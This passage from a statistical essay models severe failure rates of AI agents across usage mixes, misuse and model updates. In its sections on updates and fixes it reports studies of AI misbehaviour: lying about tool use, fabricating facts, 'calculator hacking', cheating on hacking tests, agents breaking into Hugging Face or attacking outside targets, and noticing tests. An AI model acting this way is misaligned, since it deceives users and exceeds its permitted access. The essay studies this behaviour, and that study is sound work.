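The new version fails severely twice as often per session or task, and a third less often per request or hour. All four figures are correct, but a customer who wants a fixed list of tasks done should care about the rate per task. The best unit for the Poisson model is the one for which the chance of failure is most nearly constant. For example, an agent that can do damage only when it moves money or deletes files may have a steadier failure rate per payment or deletion than per session.

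Salako and Muhammad draw a related distinction between systems that run continuously, where time is a natural unit of use, and safety systems that act on demand, where each decision is a natural unit. An AI agent can be both, since it may work for hours on a customer's files and also have to decide a few times a day whether to refuse an instruction.

Measuring use in requests is attractive because developers can test large numbers of them. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sends a language model the same prompt many times and estimates the probability that a single response will fail. Models with similar scores on an ordinary safety benchmark, which tries each prompt only once or a few times, could have quite different failure rates when prompts were repeated. Multiplying the probability of failure per response by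 the number of requests gives an expected number of failures.

That multiplication needs care because the test uses about 90 prompts on safety and security, so its failure rate applies to requests like those, not to requests for help with a spreadsheet. The test also counts gibberish as a failure, though gibberish is rarely severe. Broadwater treats responses as independent and warns that this may understate the uncertainty if they are correlated. Responses in a long task usually are correlated, because each step starts from the results of the last.

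### A changed mix with an unchanged model

Any single unit hides differences between kinds of use. Suppose that an agent has 0.05 severe failures per million sessions of ordinary use, in which a person checks each step, and 1.0 per million sessions of autonomous use. If 90 per cent of sessions are ordinary and 10 per cent autonomous, the overall rate is

0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.145 per million

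Customers then come to trust the agent, and the mix becomes 70 per cent ordinary and 30 per cent autonomous:

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.335 per million

The rate has more than doubled with no change to the model. An operator who saw only the total might blame the latest update and withdraw it, which would not reduce the rate.

The mix of uses can also hide a real improvement. If a new version halved both rates but arrived together with the shift in use, the overall rate would rise from 0.145 to 0.168, even though the new version would be safer at everything customers do. This combination should be common, since a more capable version encourages customers to delegate more. Changes in the model's own behaviour in production are separate from changes in the mix, but an operator can't measure them without first allowing for the mix.

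### Updating by type of use

The standard remedy in software testing is an *operational profile*, a list of the ways people use a system and each one's share of use. Salako and Muhammad divide driving into narrow "operational slices", such as a dry city street by day at 10 to 15 metres per second with version 5.2 of the software. Their model assumes that the mix within the chosen slice is stable. An AI operator might divide use by the tools the agent can access, the degree of supervision and the length of the task.

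Each type i then has its own Gamma distribution, to which the operator adds that type's failures and exposure. For a future mix with shares w_i, the expected overall rate is

Σ w_i × (α_i + n_i)/(β_i + E_i)

*Reweighting* means changing the shares w_i to match a different mix. The operator can use it to estimate next quarter's rate, or the rate for a customer whose staff use the agent almost entirely without supervision.

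Suppose the invented agent's 18 million sessions were 16.2 million ordinary and 1.8 million autonomous ones, with one failure in each group, and the operator uses a Gamma(1, 2) prior for the failure rate in each group.

| Type of use | Posterior | Mean (per million) | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gamma(2, 18.2) | 0.11 | 0.013 to 0.31 |
| Autonomous | Gamma(2, 3.8) | 0.53 | 0.06 to 1.47 |

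The expected overall rate is 0.15 with the old 90/10 mix, the same as before the split. With a 70/30 mix it rises to 0.23, but an operator without the split would still expect 0.15.

Dividing the record by type of use leaves fewer failures in each type. The upper end of the interval for autonomous use is 23 times the lower end, compared with 12 times for the undivided record. The prior also gets more than half the weight in the estimate, because 1.8 million sessions have a credibility weight of only 1.8/3.8, or 47 per cent. Waymo's short record in Atlanta had the same weakness.

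Finer divisions soon become unworkable. If the operator split the 18 million sessions into ten equal types, at least eight would have no failures. Starting each from Gamma(1, 2) would give an average rate of 0.32 per million, twice the undivided estimate, only because the operator had added ten imaginary past failures instead of one. Starting each from Gamma(0.1, 0.2) would restore the average of 0.15, but a prior with such a small α behaves like the "vague" prior and would make the types without failures seem almost perfectly safe. The operator can avoid both problems with a form of pooling, in which the estimate for each type also draws on data from the others.

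If an agent has failed severely twice, the data can probably support at most two or three types of use. The best division separates uses whose failure rates differ greatly and whose shares of total use are likely to change. Dividing supervised from autonomous use meets both conditions, while dividing use by the customer's country may meet neither.

Reweighting can't supply evidence about a use that hasn't occurred yet. If customers start letting the agent negotiate contracts, that type of use has a share w_i but no record, so its estimated rate comes entirely from the prior. The types can also drift, for example if "autonomous" means twenty minutes this quarter and six hours the next.

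Sorting the sessions also introduces errors. If an automatic classifier labels 2 per cent of ordinary sessions as autonomous, then in every 100 sessions it adds 1.8 ordinary sessions to the 10 that are autonomous. The measured rate for autonomous use would be 0.86 per million instead of 1.0. As with false flags, a small error rate in a large group has a large effect on a small one.

### Deliberate misuse

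Attackers, unlike ordinary customers, choose tasks where the agent is likely to fail, so the record of ordinary use is a poor guide to what attackers can achieve. Even 18 million sessions without a severe failure may include none of the inputs an attacker would try.

Attackers gain an advantage simply by repeating a request. Broadwater cites evidence that a model may refuse a harmful request on one attempt and comply on another. If each attempt succeeds 1 per cent of the time, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 300 attempts raise it to 95 per cent.

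Misuse also increases when people discover a weakness in the system. Suppose that a month's 10 million sessions include 1,000 attempts to make an agent steal money, and that 1 per cent succeed. These attempts make up only one session in 10,000, but they cause ten severe failures, or 1 per million sessions. If the method becomes popular and there are 10,000 attempts the next month, the rate rises to 10 per million, even though the agent and its customers are the same.

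The effects of a better safeguard are equally unpredictable. If it lowers attackers' success rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, they might give up and move to another company's agent, so misuse would fall by more than a factor of ten. Or they might automate their attempts and try ten times as often, and the number of thefts wouldn't change. We can't use the earlier record to predict which will happen, because it reflects how attackers responded to the earlier safeguard.

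An operator should therefore count misuse separately from accidents, and estimate both the chance that an attempt succeeds and the number of attempts per month. The chance of success reflects how well the safeguard works, and testers can measure it by attacking the agent themselves. The number of attempts depends on the attackers, so the operator can only monitor it and expect sudden changes. Successful attackers also try to look like ordinary customers, so both their attempts and the failures they cause are likely to have a lower p than accidents do.

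## How a model update changes the failure rate

An agent's failure rate can change even if the agent stays the same, because the mix of uses or the habits of attackers can change. Usually the agent changes too, and an "update" can mean several things.

- A *new model* replaces the neural network that decides what the agent does.
- A new *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions to the model) or a new *safeguard* changes how the same model behaves, or blocks some of its actions.
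- New *tools or permissions* let the agent do things it could not do before, such as make payments.
- A *fix* responds to a particular incident. It may take any of the other forms, but a failure determines when it happens, and this complicates the statistics.

Changing the prompt can affect the failure rate about as much as changing the model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes deliberately difficult tests in simulated workplaces, with and without a written policy on when the agent must ask the user for approval. For the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the rate of unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised payments and data leaks, from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. With the policy still in place, replacing Sol with Astra reduced the rate further, to 3.0 per cent. But adding the policy to Astra reduced its rate only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, so an operator could not have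 predicted the policy's effect on Astra from its effect on Sol.

An outside assessor can see only some of these changes.

| Change | What an outsider can see |
|---|---|
| New model | Usually the name and release date, but not always later revisions under the same name |
| System prompt or safeguard | Little, unless the developer announces it |
| Tools or permissions | New products, but not the permissions that each customer grants |
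| Fix after an incident | Only what the developer discloses |

An assessor who wanted to explain a jump in the failure rate would need a dated log of changes to the deployed system. The system card has a public change log, but it lists only edits to the document. OpenAI does announce some safeguards, and it reported that those for GPT-5.6 Sol block roughly ten times more potentially harmful cyber activity than earlier ones did. It also warns that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched. In September 2026 it introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, so Astra took on a new kind of work without a new model release.

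### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ordinary use before and after an update, and tested whether OpenAI could have forecast the change. They take real conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next response. An automated grader flags misbehaviour, and the share of responses flagged is the forecast. After the release, they check the forecast by running the same grader on real traffic.

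The study covers about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 of them with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excludes business customers, coding agents and conversations with attached files. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, of which 11 are harmful content and most of the others are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

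For nine of the content categories, the paper gives the observed rate under all four models. The figures are per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
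| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 |
| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |

The rates did not fall steadily as the models improved. The rate for hate tripled, then halved, then doubled. The median of the 27 changes from one model to the next was a factor of about 1.5. A change of that size would be small compared with the uncertainty for an agent with only two severe failures, whose credible interval spans a factor of twelve, but it would be the main source of error for an agent with hundreds.

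Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with a simple baseline, in which the previous model's rate continues unchanged. An operator who adds an old version's record to a new version's without adjustment makes the same assumption. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's forecast was closer than the baseline in 11 of the 20 categories. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less, where the baseline was bound to do well.

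The simulation did not score best on the preregistered measure, an average score that penalises a forecast more heavily the less probable it made the observed counts. The result depended mostly on three categories that were common or badly predicted.

| Behaviour (per 100,000 responses) | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
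| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple, which the baseline missed, but its larger errors on the other two behaviors outweighed that advantage. The researchers had first recorded the earlier rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the baseline look worse. With the error corrected, the simulation did slightly worse than the baseline overall instead of slightly better, though neither difference was statistically significant.

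*Calculator hacking* is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast rate was too low by a factor of 21, and it predicted a decrease when the rate in fact tripled. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulation and the real service, not from changes in what users asked. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

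OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast over three releases was wrong by a factor of 1.5, about as large as the typical change in the nine content categories. The simulation is more useful for detecting large changes. When one of the nine rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses conversations that had caused trouble before.

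Outsiders can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. The simulation's predictions of which of two models would do better were correct 64 per cent of the time. This gives an outside assessor some evidence about a new model, but not about a change to the prompt or safeguards that the developer keeps private.

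### Changes between releases

A failure rate can change while a model is in service, not only when a new model replaces it. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. For the categories that changed most, the change between models was larger. The comparison leaves out GPT-5.4 because their record of it was too short.

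One confounder is that OpenAI changed system prompts and made other adjustments during these deployments. Some of the apparent variation within a model may therefore come from updates that an outsider could not see. OpenAI cautions that drift in user traffic and in its own data processing affects its estimates for GPT-5.5.

Chance probably explains some of the variation too. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, there were about 14,000 a week. A misbehaviour with a constant rate of 10 per 100,000 would appear 1.4 times a week on average, and could easily appear three times one week and not at all the next. That would count as a large change in the study's weekly comparison.

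The release of a new model is a poor signal for when to distrust the old failure record. An operator who restarts the count at every release but ignores prompt changes may throw away useful evidence after a release and keep misleading evidence after a prompt change.

### Common misbehaviour and severe failures

All this evidence concerns behaviour far more common than severe failure. The rarest of the 20 behaviours under GPT-5.4 occurred 22 times per million responses. That is about 200 times the invented agent's observed rate of 0.11 severe failures per million sessions, although a response and a session are different units. At the agent's rate, there would be only a 13 per cent chance of at least one severe failure in 1.3 million sessions.

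OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. An audit of the GPT-5.4 conversations found no new type of misbehaviour, but the researchers designed it to rule out only types more common than about 3 per 100,000. A new way for the agent to destroy a customer's data could be a hundred times rarer than that and still account for most severe failures.

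The stability of common misbehaviour is therefore only indirect evidence about severe failures, and it is weaker because different kinds of misbehaviour don't rise and fall together. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, 13 of the 20 rates rose and 7 fell. The rate of lying about tools tripled, while the rate of *confirmation hacking*, in which the model asks needless questions instead of doing the task, fell by 60 per cent.

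A later simulation is closer to the invented agent's work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff with both Sol and Astra. A monitor flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. Sol received 73 flags and Astra 34, a fall of 53 per cent. If the two counts are treated as independent and Poisson, the 95 per cent range for the reduction is roughly 30 to 69 per cent.

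That looks like a real improvement. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for Sol, but excluding the tasks where either model showed such signs left a similar reduction of 57 per cent. Although the total number of flags fell, flags for searching for passwords and other credentials became more frequent, so Astra could be more dangerous for a customer whose main route to severe failure is stolen credentials. A new model also doesn't always do better. In an earlier simulation of coding work, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

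### When an incident leads to a fix

When a severe failure leads to a fix, the estimated failure rate can rise even though the true rate has probably fallen. After three months, the invented agent's posterior is Gamma(3, 20), with a mean of 0.15 severe failures per million sessions. Suppose a third failure happens in the next session. The posterior becomes Gamma(4, 20), and the mean rises by a third, to 0.20. The operator then finds that a tool let the agent overwrite backups, and removes the tool.

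Both changes make sense. The failure is evidence that the old agent was more dangerous than the operator thought, and the fix means that the old agent is no longer in use. If the fix removes a fraction f of the failure rate, the estimate for the repaired agent is 0.20 × (1 − f). This is lower than the original 0.15 only if f is above a quarter. In general, if the posterior before the failure was Gamma(a, b), the fix must remove more than

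1/(a + 1)

of the rate for the estimate to end up lower than before the failure. With a = 3 that is 25 per cent. With a = 21, as for the agent with 20 failures in 180 million sessions, it is less than 5 per cent. A short record therefore needs a more effective fix to offset the bad news.

Deleting a failure from the record once its cause is fixed discards evidence about how many other faults remain. An operator who fixed and deleted every failure would always have a count of zero, so an agent with ten failures in 18 million sessions would get the same estimate as one with none. But ten separate faults in so short a time suggest that many more remain.

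Before-and-after comparisons can also make an ineffective fix look successful if the operator made it in response to an unusually bad month, because the next month is usually better anyway. Suppose an agent has a constant rate of 0.1 severe failures per million sessions and runs 10 million sessions a month, so it averages one severe failure a month. The operator changes the prompt because one month had three. Even if the change has no effect, there is a 92 per cent chance that the next month will have fewer than three.

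A longer test helps only slowly. If the invented agent had two severe failures in the 18 million sessions before a fix and none in the 18 million after it, the fix might still have done nothing. An agent whose rate stayed at 0.11 per million sessions would have a 14 per cent chance of completing the second 18 million without a severe failure.

A fix may also work much better on the original failure than on related ones. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then tightened its controls on training and testing, and built a new test with a similar opportunity to cheat on very hard hacking problems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, cheated in 55.4 per cent of attempts, and Astra in none. OpenAI says it did not train Astra on copies of this test, though it did penalise cheating in other tasks.

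The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on different simulated hacking problems, in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 attempts when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out using it more explicitly. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real work. But an assessor who saw only OpenAI's test would have concluded that the problem was gone.

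### Reliability growth models

The value of f depends on how failures are spread across the remaining faults. Fixing a fault that causes most failures removes most of the risk, but fixing one of thousands of faults that each rarely cause a failure removes almost none of it. Software engineers have studied this problem since around 1970 with *reliability growth models*, which describe how the failure rate changes as people find and fix faults.

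The Jelinski-Moranda model, from 1972, makes the simplest assumptions. The software starts with N faults, each of which adds the same amount φ to the failure rate. Every failure reveals one fault, and the developers remove it at once without introducing another. After i fixes the rate is

φ × (N − i)

so it falls by the same amount each time and eventually reaches zero.

The Goel-Okumoto model, from 1979, also assumes perfect fixes, but its failure rate declines smoothly with exposure E:

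a × b × e^(−bE)

Here a is the expected number of failures if the software runs forever, and b is the speed at which the faults are found. The failures form a Poisson process with a falling rate. Once the analyst has set a and b, the predicted rate depends only on the amount of use, not on how many failures have occurred.

Bev Littlewood and John Verrall proposed a less optimistic model in 1973, which treats the effect of each fix as uncertain. Before the i-th failure, the rate is a random draw from Gamma(α, ψ(i)), where ψ(i) usually grows with i. The average rate, α/ψ(i), therefore falls as fixes accumulate, but any one fix can make the software worse.

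The Poisson-Gamma update adds 1 to α for each failure, which raises the average failure rate. Littlewood-Verrall also uses a gamma distribution for the failure rate, but it increases the second parameter after each failure and fix, which lowers the average.

The difference is visible when each model starts the invented agent at 0.2 severe failures per million sessions. Jelinski-Moranda does this with N = 5 and φ = 0.04, Goel-Okumoto with a = 5 and b = 0.04, and Littlewood-Verrall with α = 2 and ψ(i) = 5 + 5i. The second failure comes at the end of the 18 million sessions and the third immediately afterwards, and the developer tries to fix each one. The Poisson-Gamma row uses the agent's usual prior, Gamma(1, 2).

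| Model | Expected rate after two failures | Expected rate after a third |
|---|---|---|
| Poisson-Gamma, no allowance for fixes | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Jelinski-Moranda | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Goel-Okumoto | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Littlewood-Verrall | 0.10 | 0.08 |

With these numbers, Littlewood-Verrall gives a 35 per cent chance that the first fix made the agent worse. The other two growth models rule that out.

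The table treats the parameters as known. In practice, an analyst estimates them from the gaps between failures. A third failure straight after the second would therefore also suggest more faults or weaker fixes, and the expected rate might rise after all. If the gaps show no sign of lengthening, the best-fitting number of faults in Jelinski-Moranda is infinite. Two or three failures are far too few to estimate the parameters, so an operator who used one of these models would have to choose them, and that choice would mostly determine the answer.

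Zhao and colleagues had much more data when they fitted growth models to 528 disengagements of Waymo's test cars over 51 months. After each disengagement, the models predicted the distance to the next one. Goel-Okumoto's predictions were too long and Littlewood-Verrall's were too short. After the researchers corrected each model for its past errors, most of the predictions were close together, with medians of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles. They recommend comparing several models on the history of the system in question rather than trusting any one in advance.

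*Good enough reliability models*, a post on the software-engineering blog The Shape of Code, argues that there is too little evidence to show that any reliability model consistently predicts better than the rest. Nearly all the data behind these models come from systems built in the 1960s and 1970s.

The assumptions of the three reliability models suit repairs such as removing a faulty tool or correcting a permission check, which resemble fixing a bug in ordinary software. They suit retraining less well, because it can change thousands of behaviours at once, as the mixed results for GPT-5.4 show. Littlewood-Verrall seems the most suitable of the three for retraining, since it allows for an update that raises the failure rate. But it still assumes an average trend, which a new model with new permissions may not follow.

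Zhao and colleagues give a more basic reason not to use growth models to certify a safety-critical system. Even a model with an excellent record can't justify high confidence in the latest change, because that change may have broken the trend, and the model's estimates would not reflect this until the next failure. If an update doubled the invented agent's rate from 0.11 to 0.22 per million, the next failure would come after 4.5 million sessions on average, and a single failure would be weak evidence that the rate had changed.

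## Carrying evidence from one version to the next

The new version of the invented agent has had no severe failures in its first 4 million sessions. The old version's posterior is Gamma(3, 20), based on the original Gamma(1, 2) prior and two failures in 18 million sessions. The operator must decide how much of that old record applies to the new version. There are four common ways to treat it.

- *Full carry-over* treats the two versions as one system and simply continues the count.
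- *Discounting* multiplies both numbers in the old posterior by a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, here a quarter, before adding the new sessions.
- A *power prior* keeps the first prior whole and discounts only the old data, so that two failures in 18 million sessions count as half a failure in 4.5 million.
- A *reset* discards the old record and returns to the first prior.

| Treatment | Before the new sessions | After 4 million clean sessions | Mean (per million) | 95% upper limit | Chance that the rate exceeds 0.3 |
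|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full carry-over | Gamma(3, 20) | Gamma(3, 24) | 0.125 | 0.26 | 3% |
| Discounting to a quarter | Gamma(0.75, 5) | Gamma(0.75, 9) | 0.083 | 0.28 | 4% |
| Power prior, weight 0.25 | Gamma(1.5, 6.5) | Gamma(1.5, 10.5) | 0.143 | 0.37 | 10% |
| Reset | Gamma(1, 2) | Gamma(1, 6) | 0.167 | 0.50 | 17% |

If a regulator wanted 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 0.3, the agent would pass under the first two treatments and fail under the other two, even though the evidence is the same.

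The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 supports a reset. According to Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, it accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They call this too harsh. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, though less so, and it is hard to say how much less. A reset also puts more weight on the first prior, which in the agent's case was little more than a guess.

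### Why forgetting can lower the estimate

Discounting gives the lowest mean of the four, even though it discards three-quarters of a record that contains two failures, because it shrinks the old failures and the old exposure in the same proportion. The old mean stays at 0.15 but is now based on 5 million sessions instead of 20 million. This gives the new version's clean record a credibility weight of 4/9, or 44 per cent, compared with 4/24, or 17 per cent, under full carry-over. Because the new version's raw rate is zero, giving it more weight lowers the estimate.

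The upper limit is at first slightly higher under discounting than under full carry-over, as it should be when the operator claims to know less. Once the new version has run for about 5 million clean sessions, the limit under discounting becomes the lower of the two. After 10 million, the limit is 0.17 with discounting and 0.21 with full carry-over.

Repeated discounting is worse. Suppose that three new versions in a row each complete 18 million sessions without a severe failure, and that the operator applies the same treatment at every release. The 95 per cent upper limits at the end are

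- full carry-over: 0.085 per million
- discounting to a quarter: 0.010
- power prior, weight 0.25: 0.12
- reset: 0.15

The operator who discounts most of the record at each release ends up claiming a limit eight times lower than the operator who keeps all of it. Three discounts have reduced α from 3 to 0.05, which makes the estimate too optimistic, as it was with the "vague" prior.

The power prior escapes this because of what it puts in place of the forgotten evidence. With weight w on the old data, it equals w times the old posterior plus (1 − w) times the first prior, in both parameters:

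α = 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5

β = 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 2 = 6.5

Plain discounting leaves out the power prior's second term. That term keeps α from dropping below 1, its value in the first prior, and moves the estimate back towards the operator's original opinion as the old evidence fades. When failures are few, the power prior is therefore a much safer way to reduce the weight of old evidence.

### The discounted update

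Discounting may look like an arbitrary adjustment, but it is the exact Bayesian answer if the failure rate changes in a particular random way. Suppose the old rate λ has the distribution Gamma(a, b), and the release multiplies it by a random factor:

new rate = λ × B/g

Here g is the discount factor and B is a random number between 0 and 1 with the distribution Beta(ga, (1 − g)a), whose mean is g. The average multiple is therefore 1, so the release is expected neither to help nor to harm. A result that Eugene Lukacs published in 1955 implies that λ × B has the distribution Gamma(ga, b). Dividing by g changes the second parameter, which gives Gamma(ga, gb). The usual two additions then bring in the new version's n failures and exposure E:

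Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(ga, gb) → Gamma(ga + n, gb + E)

The middle step leaves the mean at a/b and multiplies the variance by 1/g, so g = 1/4 quadruples it. Sokolov and Soyer (2026) use the same discounting step in *Bayesian Dynamic Gamma Models for Route-Level Travel Time Reliability* to follow changing traffic on a Chicago expressway, though their data are travel times rather than counts.

R. L. Smith and J. E. Miller proposed such a model in 1986 for exponentially distributed data, such as waiting times. Andrew Harvey and Cristiano Fernandes extended the approach to Poisson counts in 1989. In *Non-Gaussian Structural Time Series Models* (1990), Fernandes applied it to the number of goals England scored in each football match against Scotland at Hampden Park, a long series of small counts from a team whose players kept changing.

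An operator can also discount every month, to allow for changes that nobody announced. The estimate then becomes, apart from a fading contribution from the prior, a ratio of weighted sums:

(nₜ + g nₜ₋₁ + g² nₜ₋₂ + …) / (Eₜ + g Eₜ₋₁ + g² Eₜ₋₂ + …)

Last month's failures and sessions count in full, those of the month before count g times as much, and so on. If exposure is the same every month, the remembered exposure b stops growing once each month's addition only replaces what the operator forgets. At that point b = gb + E, so

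b = E/(1 − g)

This sets a floor under the uncertainty. The table assumes 10 million sessions a month and a true rate of 0.1 per million.

| Monthly discount factor | Remembered exposure (millions of sessions) | Remembered failures, on average | Relative standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 2 | 71% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 5 | 45% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 20 | 22% |
| 1 (no discounting) | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | Falls towards zero |

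With a factor of 0.8, an estimate from ten years of data is no more precise than one from two years. This limit suits a system that keeps changing, and it prevents the false confidence that would come from an interval that kept narrowing.

Insurers face the same choice when they estimate how much they will still have to pay on past claims. Wüthrich (2026), in *Exponential Seniority Weighting Chain-Ladder Reserving*, reports that many use a rolling window, which counts recent years in full and ignores earlier ones. He objects that the window wastes the earlier data, and that needing one shows the underlying model is wrong to assume a constant pattern of payments. His own model lets the pattern change from year to year, and from it he derives weights that decline exponentially for older data. A reset at every release amounts to a rolling window one version long, so the same objections apply.

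Fernandes estimates the discount factor from the data by choosing the value that makes the observed series most probable. This method needs a long series, and the invented agent's record covers only four periods, with 0, 1, 1 and 0 failures in 3, 5, 10 and 4 million sessions. With a starting prior of Gamma(1, 2), that record is only 1.4 times as probable with no discounting as with a discount factor of 0.5 between periods. This difference is too small to settle the choice, so the operator has to use judgement.

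### Variance without limit

Ahn, Jeong and colleagues (2023) prove another weakness of Harvey and Fernandes's model in *A Classification of Observation-Driven State-Space Count Models for Panel Data*. If exposure stays within bounds, the variance of the rate grows to infinity over time, because each step multiplies the rate by a new random factor and nothing pulls it back. This is hard to believe for a motorist, because even a driver whose habits change stays within the range of human driving.

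Their remedy uses two discount factors, a larger one for β and a smaller one for α, and makes up the difference in α from a fixed baseline. In the notation used here, with a baseline rate of m and factors g* ≤ g**, the step between periods becomes

Gamma(a, b) → Gamma(g*a + (g** − g*) m b, g**b)

The new mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the baseline, where the old mean has weight g*/g**. The variance can grow, shrink to zero or stay within limits, depending on how the analyst sets the factors. Ahn and colleagues think staying within limits is probably the most realistic for car insurance, because the insurer keeps learning about a driver but never knows the current risk exactly.

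The step from Gamma(3, 20) to Gamma(1.5, 6.5) is of this kind, with the first prior's mean of 0.5 as the baseline. For an AI agent, the baseline deserves more thought than the discount factor because the estimate returns to it when the evidence runs out. A baseline of 0.5 is pessimistic for an agent whose only observed failure rate is 0.11, but it is a reasonable precaution if the next version may have new permissions.

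### Letting the data choose the weight

Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen introduced power priors in 2000 for studies that can draw on earlier ones. As *BayesPPDSurv* (2024), a paper on a software package for planning such studies, explains, the analyst raises the likelihood of the old data to a power between 0 and 1. Zero ignores the old data, and one gives the full posterior from them. Raising the Poisson likelihood, λⁿ e^(−λE), to the power w gives

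λ^(wn) e^(−λwE)

so the update adds wn failures and wE sessions. Each old data set can have its own weight. An operator with records of three earlier versions might give 0.5 to one that differs only in its system prompt and 0.1 to one that used another model.

The operator can give the weight w its own prior and update it along with the rate, but for the invented agent the data barely change the weight. *On the normalized power prior* (2020) works out this method for Poisson counts with a Gamma prior. If the operator starts with every weight between 0 and 1 equally probable, the average weight is 0.50, and the new version's 4 million clean sessions raise it only to 0.53.

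More data would be of limited help. Shen (2023), in *Optimal Priors for the Discounting Parameter of the Normalized Power Prior*, reports a proof that, for a broad class of models, the weight on the old data goes to zero as the data accumulate if the old and new data differ at all, and does not go to one even if they agree perfectly. *Normalized power priors always discount historical data* (2022) gives an example in which the old estimate is 0.16 and the new one is 0.15, with the same standard error. The result is practically as favourable to the old data as the method permits, yet the old data are still discounted. Shen therefore proposes choosing a prior for the weight that borrows more when the two data sets agree and less when they conflict.

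### When each version's rate is a random multiple of the last

A more natural way to set the weight is to ask how much an update usually changes the failure rate. The random factor behind discounting implies a strange range of changes. With g = 0.25 and a = 3, an update can raise the rate at most fourfold, because B cannot exceed 1, but has a 12 per cent chance of cutting it to less than a tenth of its previous value. That discount factor is unsuitable for an operator who finds this too hopeful.

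A *lognormal* multiple makes increases and decreases by the same factor equally likely, so the rate is as likely to double as to halve. Suppose half of all updates raise or lower the rate by a factor of more than 1.5, which is the typical size of change between successive OpenAI models for the common kinds of misbehaviour. Then about 5 per cent of updates change it by a factor of more than 3.2, and the relative variance of the multiple (its variance divided by the square of its mean) is 0.44.

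For a Gamma distribution the relative variance is 1/α. When the rate is multiplied by an independent random factor with relative variance v, the result has relative variance

(1 + 1/α)(1 + v) − 1

and the Gamma distribution that matches it has an α equal to the inverse of this. The table compares the α that survives the update with what a fixed discount factor of a quarter would leave.

| α of the old posterior | α after a lognormal multiple | Share kept | α after discounting to a quarter |
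|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1 | 36% | 0.75 |
| 21 | 2.0 | 9% | 5.3 |
| 101 | 2.2 | 2% | 25 |
| No limit | 2.3 | 0% | No limit |

However long the old version ran, its record is worth at most 2.3 failures as evidence about the new one, because even an operator who knew the old rate exactly would be unsure how the update changed it. A fixed discount factor sets no such limit. It discounts the invented agent's short record somewhat too much and a long record far too little. With a long record, it would imply that the operator knew the new version's rate to within about 20 per cent before that version had run.

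For the invented agent, applying the multiple changes Gamma(3, 20) to roughly Gamma(1.1, 6.1). The mean rises from 0.15 to 0.18 because doubling a rate raises it by more than halving lowers it. After 4 million clean sessions, the mean is about 0.11 and the upper limit about 0.3. Both fall between the results from discounting and from the power prior. This calculation assumes that severe failures vary from version to version about as much as common misbehaviour does. If they vary more, the old record is even weaker evidence about the new version.

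### Change points

Random multiples suit a system that changes a little at every step. A *change-point model* instead assumes that the rate stays constant until some moment and then jumps. *Bayesian Analysis of a Poisson Process With a Change-Point* (Raftery and Akman, 1986) describes one such model. This approach suits agents well because many updates probably leave the rate of severe failures unchanged, while a few, such as a new permission to make payments, could change it greatly.

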